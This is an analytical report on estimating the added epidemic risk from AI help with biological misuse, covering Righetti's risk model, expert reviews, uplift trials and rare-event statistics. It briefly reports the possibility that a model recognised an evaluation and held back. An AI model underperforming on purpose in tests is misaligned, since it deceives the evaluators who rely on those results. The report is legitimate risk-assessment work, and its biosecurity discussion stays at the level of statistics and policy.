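Righetti's probabilities nearly match the simple products, but his death estimates are only about half as high, mainly because 2.5 million is a mean, not a median. His 90% interval for D runs from 0.1 million to 10 million, and a lognormal distribution with that interval has a mean of about 2.7 million but a median of only 1 million. With 1 million, the products are about 1,500 and 11,300 deaths, much closer to his results. Rounding accounts for some of the remaining gap. Medians also don't add up across groups as means do.

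So the 2,000 and 14,000 are medians of expected deaths, but comparing the deaths with costs requires means. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, the widths of the intervals imply means about four times as high, or about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and 58,000 with it. The AI system would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, whereas Righetti gets 12,000 by subtracting one median from the other.

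He values the 12,000 deaths at $8.75 million each, following American government practice, which gives about $100 billion a year. His appendix also considers a figure of $3 million for worldwide use, which would give $36 billion. Economic losses would add roughly $0.6 million per death. On GovAI's web page for the same report, the probability instead rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, and about 10,000 expected deaths a year are valued at $120 billion. Anyone citing the model should state which version they mean.

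### Where the increase comes from

The laboratory trial would measure only one of the changes in the AI column, the rise in science graduates' success from 1% to 11%. Righetti assumes the others. Adding them to the simple calculation one at a time shows how much they matter.

| Change, in the order added | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
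| PhDs' success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.58% |
| Other people's success rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.13% |

The measured change accounts for about a third of the increase. The last row adds the most, partly because it doubles numbers that the other changes have already raised. Righetti's reason for the doubling is that more people would try if they knew AI had improved their chances. This is plausible, but no laboratory trial could test it.

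The result of the second test, on attack plans, does not change the calculation. Righetti expects AI to help with practical obstacles, but he also expects the people who newly succeed in the laboratory to be less able on average than those who could already succeed. He assumes these effects cancel out, so he leaves O unchanged.

AI also shifts most of the risk from PhDs to science graduates. Without AI, PhDs make up a fifth of the people capable of a release but account for three-quarters of expected releases, because they are judged ten times as likely as science graduates to attempt one. With AI, science graduates account for about 60% of expected releases.

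In a second scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. E rises to 30%. D rises to 10 million, and its interval now extends to 100 million. The probability of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3% a year, but median expected deaths reach 52,000.

### How good the estimates are

The evidence is best for **A**, the number of people. The United States awards about 2,600 relevant biology PhDs a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16 yearly cohorts, by 0.6 to count only those with enough money, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world, which gives about 87,000. He uses 16 cohorts rather than the 45 of working age because older cohorts were smaller and their skills may be out of date. He then raises the total to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

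Laboratory success, **L**, depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti looked at past terrorist plots, a survey of experts and forecasters and, as a rough check, at how quickly people abandon diets and New Year's resolutions. He concluded that about half of attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in a month, 16% would stop between three and six months, 8% between six months and a year, and 8% would continue beyond a year. The median survey answers for science graduates' chances were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Combining the two gives

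0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% ≈ 1%

Most of that 1% comes from the few who persist for at least a year. To raise the overall rate much, AI would therefore have to help beginners succeed within three to six months, before most of them give up.

Estimates for PhDs vary more. The survey implied a success rate of about 11%, while an earlier panel of 12 experts estimated 55% to 75% for highly skilled individuals. Righetti chose 20%. If the earlier panel is right, the baseline risk is much higher than he thinks, but AI can add less to the risk from this group because a success rate of 65% can't double.

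He estimated **O** by comparing the problem with other kinds of crime, and the estimate depends heavily on which kind is used. Two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War at least injured the target, while 18 of 23 elaborate heists succeeded. Individuals seeking biological agents obtained them in ten of 48 recorded cases.

Reviewers also pointed out that someone able enough to succeed in the laboratory is probably better than average at everything else. Righetti writes that he raised the figure for less trained attackers from about 20% to 50% for this reason, but his table has 26%. Using 50% would almost double the probability of an epidemic with AI, to nearly 2% a year, but would hardly change the probability without AI, which would be 0.19%.

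The evidence for **R**, the yearly probability of trying, is much weaker. One database lists 13 people or groups who pursued biological agents other than toxins between 1993 and 2024. If half had science degrees, that works out to one case per 100 million science graduates a year. Many of the 13 wouldn't have wanted an epidemic, but other cases probably went unrecorded. Righetti assumes that these errors roughly cancel.

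His other main comparison contains a mistake. In the main text he puts plots against American presidents at 32 per 400 million people a year, or about 0.1 per million. His appendix gives one per 400 million, or 0.0025 per million, which is correct for 32 plots since the war among an average of 175 million adults. His final figure for science graduates, 0.03, is midway between 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale, so the mistake may have raised it.

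The appendix also reaches a different overall conclusion, that about one person in a billion (0.001 per million) would seriously try in a given year. The model's figure for science graduates is 30 times higher, and is above the top of the appendix's 90% interval. Lowering R by a factor of 30 for every group would reduce the yearly probability of an epidemic to about 0.005% without AI and 0.04% with it.

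Another check suggests that R is too high. If the model's rates apply to everyone in each group, including those with no chance of success, they imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, or nearly 80 in 30 years. That is six times the number of cases in the database. Attempts can easily go unnoticed, especially when people give up after a month. Some specialists told Righetti that attempts to use one well-known poison in the United States were more than 30 times as common as public records show. But for the model's rates to be right, there would have to be a similar number of hidden attempts at something much harder.

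**E** is the product of three guesses: a 40% chance that some known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then takes off. The result is 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%. For security, he withholds most of his reasoning, so outsiders can't check it. Survey respondents were split between those who thought a suitable virus almost certainly exists and those who thought it almost certainly doesn't, so an average of 40% represents neither view.

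He bases **D** on the record of natural epidemics. Most of the sources he compared give an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but excluding events that killed more than 100 million lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. His own interval ends at 10 million, although he puts COVID-19's excess deaths at about 20 million over three years, so the baseline gives little weight to the worst outcomes.

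R and D contribute most to the width of the final interval. For PhDs, each spans a factor of 100, compared with ten for A and for L, four for E and 2.5 for O. If the inputs are independent and roughly lognormal, R and D each account for about 38% of the variance in the logarithm of expected deaths. Better laboratory trials would improve the estimate of L but could narrow the final interval only slightly.

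Even so, the interval is probably too narrow. The yearly probability of a release runs from 0.02% to 6% for PhDs alone, a factor of 300, but from 0.1% to 8% for all three groups together, a factor of only 80. The interval narrows like this when a simulation draws each group's values separately, because a low draw for one group often coincides with a higher one for another. But if Righetti has overestimated how many PhDs want to cause an epidemic, he has probably overestimated it for the other groups too.

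### What the reviewers estimated

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in spring 2025. They gave their own ranges for each parameter, saw what those ranges implied, and then gave final estimates, which could differ from the model's. They could revise their estimates after seeing a summary of everyone's answers.

| | Righetti | Median of the six experts | Median of all 11 reviewers |
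|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability without AI | 0.15% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Yearly probability with AI | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths without AI | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths with AI | 14,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |

The median for a whole panel lies between the medians of its two groups, so the superforecasters' medians must have been no higher than about 0.1% and 2,000 deaths without AI, and at least 8,000 deaths with it. They expected AI to make a bigger difference than the experts did. On the inputs, the median superforecaster thought there were fewer potential attackers without a science degree than Righetti did, but that science graduates were about three times as likely to try.

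Righetti describes the reviewers' results as broadly similar to his own, which is fair given how wide the intervals are. The median expert's interval for deaths with AI runs from 500 to 550,000. But the differences matter if a regulator uses the central figures. The experts' medians rise by only 2,000 deaths, worth $17.5 billion at Righetti's valuation, and those of all 11 reviewers by 6,000, worth $52.5 billion. Neither is close to $100 billion. (The difference between two medians is not the same as the median increase, so these are only rough comparisons.)

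The agreement is also weak independent evidence, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning before giving their own. The 46 experts and 22 superforecasters in the larger survey had not seen the draft, but their median estimate of 0.3% a year for human-caused epidemics includes laboratory accidents.

### What the scope leaves out

The model covers only one route to harm. It excludes states, larger terrorist groups, agents that don't spread between people, attacks on crops, laboratory accidents and the use of a weapon as a threat. It also counts no deaths from outbreaks that kill fewer than 10,000 people. Righetti therefore suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems that reach his thresholds. The result is a lower bound only if the estimate for lone attackers is not too high, and the problems with R make this uncertain.

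The larger groups could matter a lot. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained members and wanted to kill many people, and the experts Righetti cites generally consider such groups more capable than untrained individuals. AI might raise such groups' chance of success by a smaller ratio but from a higher starting point.

Including other omitted factors would lower the estimate. The main AI scenario leaves E and D unchanged, so it does not account for AI helping health authorities detect an outbreak or develop a vaccine sooner. The model also has no parameter for how the AI system is released. It assumes that all potential attackers have a system that never refuses, which is closer to downloadable weights without safeguards than to a service that a developer monitors.

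### Why practitioners think attacks are rare

Many people who work in biosecurity think that such models put too much weight on knowledge. Professionals with decades of laboratory experience told Olvera, in interviews for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, that biological weapons are rare partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and can't vaccinate their own side without giving the plan away. For almost any goal, a bomb, a gun or a cyber attack is cheaper and more predictable. More generally, the biosecurity researcher David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism at all. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history killed five people.

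This argument concerns R in Righetti's model. A lower R reduces the risk by the same proportion with and without AI, so AI would still multiply the risk by seven, but it would add far fewer deaths. Olvera also argues that AI makes alternatives such as bombs and cyber attacks easier. If so, an attacker has no new reason to choose biology, and Righetti's doubling of R is hard to justify. Without the doubling, the probability of an epidemic with AI falls from 1.13% to 0.68% a year.

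But the cost-benefit argument applies best to attackers with a political aim. Righetti points to rarer motives, such as apocalyptic beliefs or hatred of humanity, that may make an uncontrollable weapon acceptable. He also notes that people who act alone have fewer allies to protect. Few people fit this description, but the estimate doesn't require many. At baseline, the model implies one successful release about every 130 years and one epidemic every 650, so it predicts decades without an attack. The historical record can therefore neither support Righetti's estimate nor show that it is too high.

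Practitioners also disagree about how many people are capable. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans are. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and up to three times as many if the private sector is included. Michael Montague of the Quantum Biology Institute estimated 40 to 70. Righetti's figures imply about 5,600 capable American PhDs, close to Sharkey's lower estimate.

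Montague started with up to 700,000 people and assumed that 10% had the hardest skill, 10% of laboratories had the right equipment, and 1% of people could work unsupervised for long enough. His result may be too low, because people with the hardest skill are more likely to work in well-equipped laboratories. But even if it were ten times higher, it would still be far below Sharkey's.

How much Montague's view lowers the AI estimate depends on which obstacle he is right about. If the laboratory work is harder than Righetti thinks, L is lower without AI. But the AI scenario assumes a trial in which another 10% of science graduates succeed, so their success rate with AI would still be at least 10%. The baseline would fall sharply and the AI result only slightly, so the relative uplift would be larger. If the obstacle is working for months without anyone noticing, O is lower, and the risk falls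 both with and without AI.

O could also be where AI helps most. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well than the laboratory work, which most AI tests cover. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, and Manheim thinks it could have killed hundreds if the cult had worked out how and where to release the chemical.

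If O is a tenth of Righetti's figures for all three groups, the probability of an epidemic is about 0.015% a year without AI and 0.11% with an AI system that helps as much in the laboratory as he assumes. If the system also raised O back to his figures, the probability would be 1.13%, more than 70 times the baseline. In this scenario, the practitioners' objection would be correct about the present, but a developer who tested only laboratory skills would miss most of the added risk.

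## Measuring how much AI helps with biological misuse

The most important input to Righetti's AI scenario is a trial result he had to assume, in which AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus. Real experiments have tested smaller parts of the problem. The cheapest ask people or AI models questions about laboratory work. Others ask people to write plans, which specialists judge. Only a few put people in a laboratory, and the largest of these had 153 participants. In experiments closer to a real attack, the benefit from AI has tended to look smaller, but researchers have also measured it less precisely.

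### Answering questions

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave the test to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. These novices alternated between tasks with access to several leading AI models of 2025 and tasks with only the internet. The table's scores for AI working alone come from Anterola and colleagues and from *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that gives the test's original results.

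| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5.1% |
| Virologists without AI | 22% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% |
| Best AI model in the original results | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | About 52% |

All-or-nothing scoring makes the gaps look larger than they are. If every question has five statements and each judgement is independent, a virologist who scores 22% judges 74% of the statements correctly, and a model that scores 44% judges 85% correctly. Random guessing would score about 3% under these assumptions, so the novices without AI did only slightly better than chance.

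The novices with AI scored well below the best models working alone. A model's own score may therefore overstate how well a person would do with its help, although people could close the gap with practice or by copying the model's answers. Safeguards did little to hinder the novices with AI, about 90% of whom gave no sign of having trouble with them.

Zhang and colleagues report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate across eight sets of tasks. This figure is an odds ratio, the factor by which AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy rose roughly 3.5 times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The difference matters if an analyst applies the result to another step. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a 50% chance of success to 81%, whereas multiplying 50% by 4.16 gives an impossible 208%. The estimate also depends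 on few people, because the same ten participants answered all the multiple-choice and short written questions.

AI didn't help on one long virology task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. The organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which suggests that AI helped on other tasks partly by finding information. But they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence.

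### Writing plans and protocols

In a RAND study published in 2024, 15 teams took part in a biological attack-planning exercise, some with only the internet and others with an AI model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. A study of 15 teams can detect only a very large effect, so the result doesn't mean that AI probably made no difference. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the study provides little evidence about current systems.

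Gupta and colleagues, most of whom were at Amazon when they did the work, ran a larger study. Participants in the biological exercise had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Some planned with AI from the start, some planned without it, and some wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI on a second day. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The researchers confirmed a material benefit from AI only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones.

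The scoring is useful for risk modelling because the specialists estimated the probability that each stage of a plan would succeed, which is the form of input a risk model needs. But these estimates are opinions about a document, and a specialist may overrate a plan that would fail in practice.

Anthropic has published the longest series of trials. In one type of trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, the benefit in these trials was notable enough to contribute to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no comparable trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

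Another kind of trial scores the laboratory protocols that people write with and without AI. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without AI, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set the threshold for concern at 2 times in advance. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and that the figures come without confidence intervals. Suppose each group had ten people and the standard deviation of their scores was half the mean. The 95% interval would then be about 1.3 to 3.1 for Opus 4.5 and about 1.2 to 2.8 for Opus 4. With intervals this wide, neither result would show whether the true value is above or below the threshold, and the rise from one model to the next could easily be chance.

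A ratio of scores is also not a ratio of success probabilities, which is what the risk model multiplies. A protocol can earn most of the available points and still contain a mistake that ruins the work. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the average number of critical failures per protocol as 5.6 with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. If failures were independent and followed a Poisson distribution, the share of protocols with none would be

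e^(−6.6) ≈ 0.14% with Opus 4.6

e^(−4.3) ≈ 1.4% with Mythos Preview

If the number of failures fell by a third, flawless protocols would be ten times as common but still rare. Real failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so there would be more flawless ones than this calculation implies. Nobody in the Mythos Preview trial produced a complete protocol.

The series doesn't show steady progress either, since Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor. That could be chance, but Anterola and colleagues raise the possibility that a model recognises a test and holds back.

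### Experts working with the latest models

More recent tests focus more on people who already have training. Anthropic distinguishes between help with known biological weapons and help with new and potentially much worse ones. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, Anthropic treats the model as capable of the first but not the second. It calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" (*claude fable 5*) and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic judged that the smaller Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though this judgment was uncertain.

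*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes the card for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. In two research scenarios, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again concluded that the model had not reached the higher threshold. thezvi agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed the decision.

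The time saved could matter even if the quality of the work hardly improves. Righetti assumes that half of attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. On that assumption, an AI system that halved the effort would double the number who persist. But participants and graders only estimated the savings here, and nobody timed a comparison group doing the same work without AI.

### A trial in the laboratory

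Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether people could do the physical laboratory work themselves. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, and were given a goal for each task but no instructions.

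The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The other results suggested somewhat more benefit from AI. On the core task that novices found easiest, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of a statistically significant difference. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people reached the step with AI than without. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses much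 more of the data.

An analyst should not apply the factor of 1.42 to each of the three core tasks separately, because that would give a combined factor of 2.9. The same statistical model estimated a factor of only 1.32 for completing the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The trial left out some obstacles and added others. Participants didn't have to buy equipment or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than in real research. But they could not study at home, and many in the AI group did not use the AI fully. For example, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single AI model.

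### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A trial can fail to find a real effect because it has too few participants. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. To detect a rise from 5% to 15%, a trial needs

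n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01 ≈ 137

people per group. Hong and colleagues had about 76. By the same approximation, a trial of that size would miss a true tripling of the success rate almost half the time. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% would take about 430 people per group.

The researchers had expected much higher success rates, 19% without AI and 40% with it, and their sample would have been large enough to detect that difference. After the trial, they calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, meaning a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

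Even so, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the trial's groups runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. This excludes the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario, at least for these tasks and for novices using mid-2025 models. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that those models had not reached the level he assumed, but poor evidence that they gave no help.

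The choice of experiment changes the risk estimate considerably. In Righetti's model, the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.15% without AI. The table shows the probability for different increases in laboratory success among people without a biology PhD, if AI changes nothing else.

| Source of the increase | Laboratory success multiplied by | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
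| Laboratory trial, central estimate | 1.42 | 0.17% |
| Laboratory trial, top of the interval | 2.62 | 0.21% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, novices | 5.4 | 0.31% |

The increases are small partly because PhDs account for three-quarters of the baseline, and the trial did not test how much AI helps them. In a Guardian report relayed by Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, Filippa Lentzos, a security specialist at King's College London, says that AI amplifies existing expertise. If she is right, trials with novices may miss the people AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped, but they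 could test this on only one task, and all their participants were close to beginners.

### Information or practical skill

Hong and colleagues chose their AI models partly for high scores on biological tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, but the models did not lead more people to complete the core tasks. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. If novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, better answers to their questions will add little risk. If novices already pass the informational part of an attack 40% of the time, perfect information can raise their overall chance of success at most 2.5-fold.

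*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the trial's records, gives a different explanation. It looks at a task that began with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer. In the original records, 56 people in the AI group got past this choice but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that work by hand was the main obstacle. However, participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. The success rate for the work by hand was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). Many of the others had followed wrong advice from the AI.

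This makes the trial less reassuring about newer systems. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. If all 60 people who started the task had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This is probably an overestimate, because those who chose correctly may also have had better manual skills. Published uplift trials with 2026 models have so far tested written work, so nobody knows how much of the improvement carries over to the laboratory.

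Biosecurity researchers also disagree about how long practical skills take to learn. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and their colleagues at the non-profit SecureBio argue that "tacit knowledge" covers very different abilities. They say basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills. The laboratory trial partly supports them, since more than half of the novices without AI managed one core task that the trial's organisers had expected to be hard. But only 6.6% of that group completed all three core tasks, so learning individual techniques in a few weeks is not enough for most people to carry out a longer sequence.

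Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages and find that most AI tests cover planning and some technical knowledge. The later stages, which depend more on physical work and tacit knowledge, have no widely accepted tests. They expect these stages to limit attackers for now. But they caution that some stages have alternative routes, so a model that allows only one makes them look harder than they are. They also caution that laboratory automation could turn some physical obstacles into problems that AI can solve, which would make a rising score on a knowledge test more worrying.

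### Why there is no numerical limit yet

For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues could base a rule on whether a model completes a simulated attack from start to finish. They looked for an equivalent biological measure on which scores could still rise, that other researchers had validated and that covered the full path to harm. None of the measures they examined met all three conditions.

| Indicator | Room to rise | Validated by others | Part of the path covered |
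|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | Some technical knowledge |
| Long written questions about biological threats | No | Yes | Planning |
| ProtocolQA (finding faults in protocols) | Little | Yes | Planning and some technical knowledge |
| Anthropic's uplift trials | Not applicable | No | Nearly all |

Anterola and colleagues propose no numerical limit for biological misuse, and they do not give even illustrative figures for the number of attempts or deaths. To set a limit, they would need estimates of how much AI helps at each stage that holds attackers back, and no panel of experts has supplied these. Even if one did, analysts could not check the estimates against real incidents, as they can for cyber attacks.

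They describe a possible future limit, under which analysts would simulate the uncertainty in the overall uplift and require stronger safeguards if the 90th percentile exceeded a set value, such as a doubling of the chance of success. The uplift would also have to come from the stages that hold attackers back, so that better answers about planning alone could not trigger the rule.

Such a rule could require stronger safeguards even for AI models that showed no significant benefit in the largest laboratory trial so far. If Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical task is roughly lognormal, its 90th percentile is about 2.1, which would exceed the limit if the rule were applied to that task alone. If a trial with four times as many people gave the same central estimate, the 90th percentile would fall to about 1.7, below the limit. A developer could therefore avoid the stronger safeguards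 by paying for better evidence, provided that it was reassuring.

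## Why the probability of the worst biological attacks is hard to estimate

The two most uncertain inputs in Righetti's estimate are how often people attempt an attack and how many people an epidemic would kill. Larger laboratory trials would not help with either. Analysts have to estimate them from events that are rare, that differ from the one they are worried about, or that have never happened.

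### What a record without attacks can show

If attacks of some kind occur independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). An upper bound on the rate, at 95% confidence, is the value at which an empty record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 / T

Fifty years without a deliberate epidemic would rule out rates above about 6% a year. That limit is 40 times Righetti's baseline of 0.15% and six times his estimate with AI. Lowering the limit to 0.15% would take 2,000 years without a deliberate epidemic.

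The same record hardly helps an analyst choose between 0.15% and 1%. Fifty years without such an epidemic have a 93% chance of happening at the lower rate and a 61% chance at the higher one, a ratio of only about 1.5. An analyst who started out thinking the two rates equally plausible would end up 60% confident in the lower one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favour would take about 350 years without an epidemic. A single epidemic would be much stronger evidence, because it is almost seven times as likely in a given year at 1% as at 0.15%.

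To get a single estimate from a record with no such attacks, the analyst has to add a prior, an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. Laplace's rule of succession treats every yearly probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After T years without an attack, it gives 1 / (T + 2), or 1.9% after 50 years. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.5 / (T + 1), or 1.0%. Switching from the first to the second roughly halves the estimate, even though neither is based on any knowledge of biology or terrorism.

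For a new AI system, the record is much shorter. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a system raised the risk from 0.15% to 1% a year or left it unchanged. Five years without an attack after its release would be only 1.04 times as likely if the risk had stayed at 0.15% as if it had risen to 1%. A regulator relying on the record alone would have to wait decades, or until an attack, to tell which was true.

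The best remedy is to divide the event into parts, some of which have happened. Paté-Cornell recommends using near misses and surrogate data from similar systems, as designers of the first nuclear power plants did when they learned from the reactors in navy submarines. Her example of ignored near misses is the 2010 oil-well disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, where the crew hoped that a well that had not yet failed would not fail while they were working on it.

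For biological attacks, a near miss is a case in which someone sought an agent and failed. The database that Righetti used has 13 such cases in 32 years, or about 0.4 a year. If chance were the only source of error, the true rate would lie between about 0.2 and 0.7 a year, which is fairly precise. But none of the 13 caused an epidemic, which is compatible with a success rate as high as 21%. Multiplying 0.4 by 21% gives an upper bound of about 8% a year, barely below the 9% implied by 32 years without such an epidemic. Besides counting near misses, analysts therefore need to know how far each person got and what stopped them, so that they can separately estimate the probability of completing the remaining steps.

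Near misses help to estimate an event's probability only if they resemble the event. A pump works in much the same way in a submarine and a power station, but someone who wanted to poison one person may have little in common with someone who wants to cause an epidemic. Using success rates from other crimes has the same problem. In Righetti's comparison, elaborate heists succeeded about 12 times as often as assassination plots, and the data don't show which crime is the better guide to biological attacks.

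*JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events* (Aftergood, 2009) reports that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, concluded that nobody can validate a model of events that have not occurred, and that decision-makers should not rely on unvalidated models. Inside Defense's *Known Unknowns* adds that JASON rejected the argument that the urgency of the threat justified relaxing the normal standards of hypothesis testing. JASON's position is a good reason not to treat 0.15% as a measurement, but a weaker reason to do without an estimate, since a regulator who decides whether to require a safeguard is acting on some view of the probability anyway.

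### Heavy tails

JASON did allow that rare events might be correlated with frequent ones, which analysts can model reliably. The simplest curve that would connect the two is a power law. Above some minimum size m, the share of events that are at least as large as x is

P(X ≥ x) = (m / x)^α

With an exponent α of 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare, and with a higher exponent they are rarer still. If α is above 1, the average size is αm / (α − 1), and events at least k times the minimum size account for a share k^(1 − α) of the expected harm. For k = 100:

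| Exponent | Share of events | Share of expected harm | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 10% | 3 times the minimum |
| 1.1 | 0.6% | 63% | 11 times the minimum |

A small sample cannot distinguish these two cases well. The standard error of an exponent α estimated from n events is roughly α / √n, so 50 events with a true exponent of 1.3 would typically give a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 1.7. At an exponent of 1 or below, the distribution has no finite average, so the average of a real sample keeps jumping upwards as larger events occur.

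Terrorism provides a test with plenty of data. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. They asked how likely it was that at least one attack in that period would kill 2,749 people or more, the toll in New York on 11 September 2001. They removed that attack from the data, drew thousands of random samples from the rest, fitted a curve to the tail of each sample and averaged the resulting probabilities. The power law had an exponent of about 1.4. (The paper gives 2.4 because it describes the probability density, which falls more steeply.)

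| Curve fitted to the tail | Probability of such an attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting point estimated | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Power law, starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

Statistical tests could not rule out any of these curves. The next deadliest attack killed about 500 people, so the estimates already differ by a factor of three at less than six times the size of any other attack in the data. Clauset and Woodard published all of the estimates because an average could hide the disagreement. Their forecasts for 2012 to 2021 ran from 4% to 94%, depending mostly on the total number of attacks they assumed. They also had to assume that the process behind the attacks stayed the same over time. Paddock (2013) notes in *Editorial* that other statisticians questioned whether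 terrorist attacks are independent and come from a single distribution.

Extending the power law to a biological attack shows how badly a reference class can fail. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, it implies one attack with a million deaths about every 70,000 years, while Righetti's baseline implies one about every 1,300 years. Nearly all the attacks in the database involved weapons such as bombs and guns, which stop killing when the attack ends, so the gap isn't evidence against his estimate. In *Risk of Catastrophic Terrorism*, Mohtadi and Murshid (2009) applied extreme-value statistics to about 26,000 observations and put the credible worst case at 5,000 to 10,000 deaths. But they warned that the tail was too pronounced to dismiss unconventional weapons.

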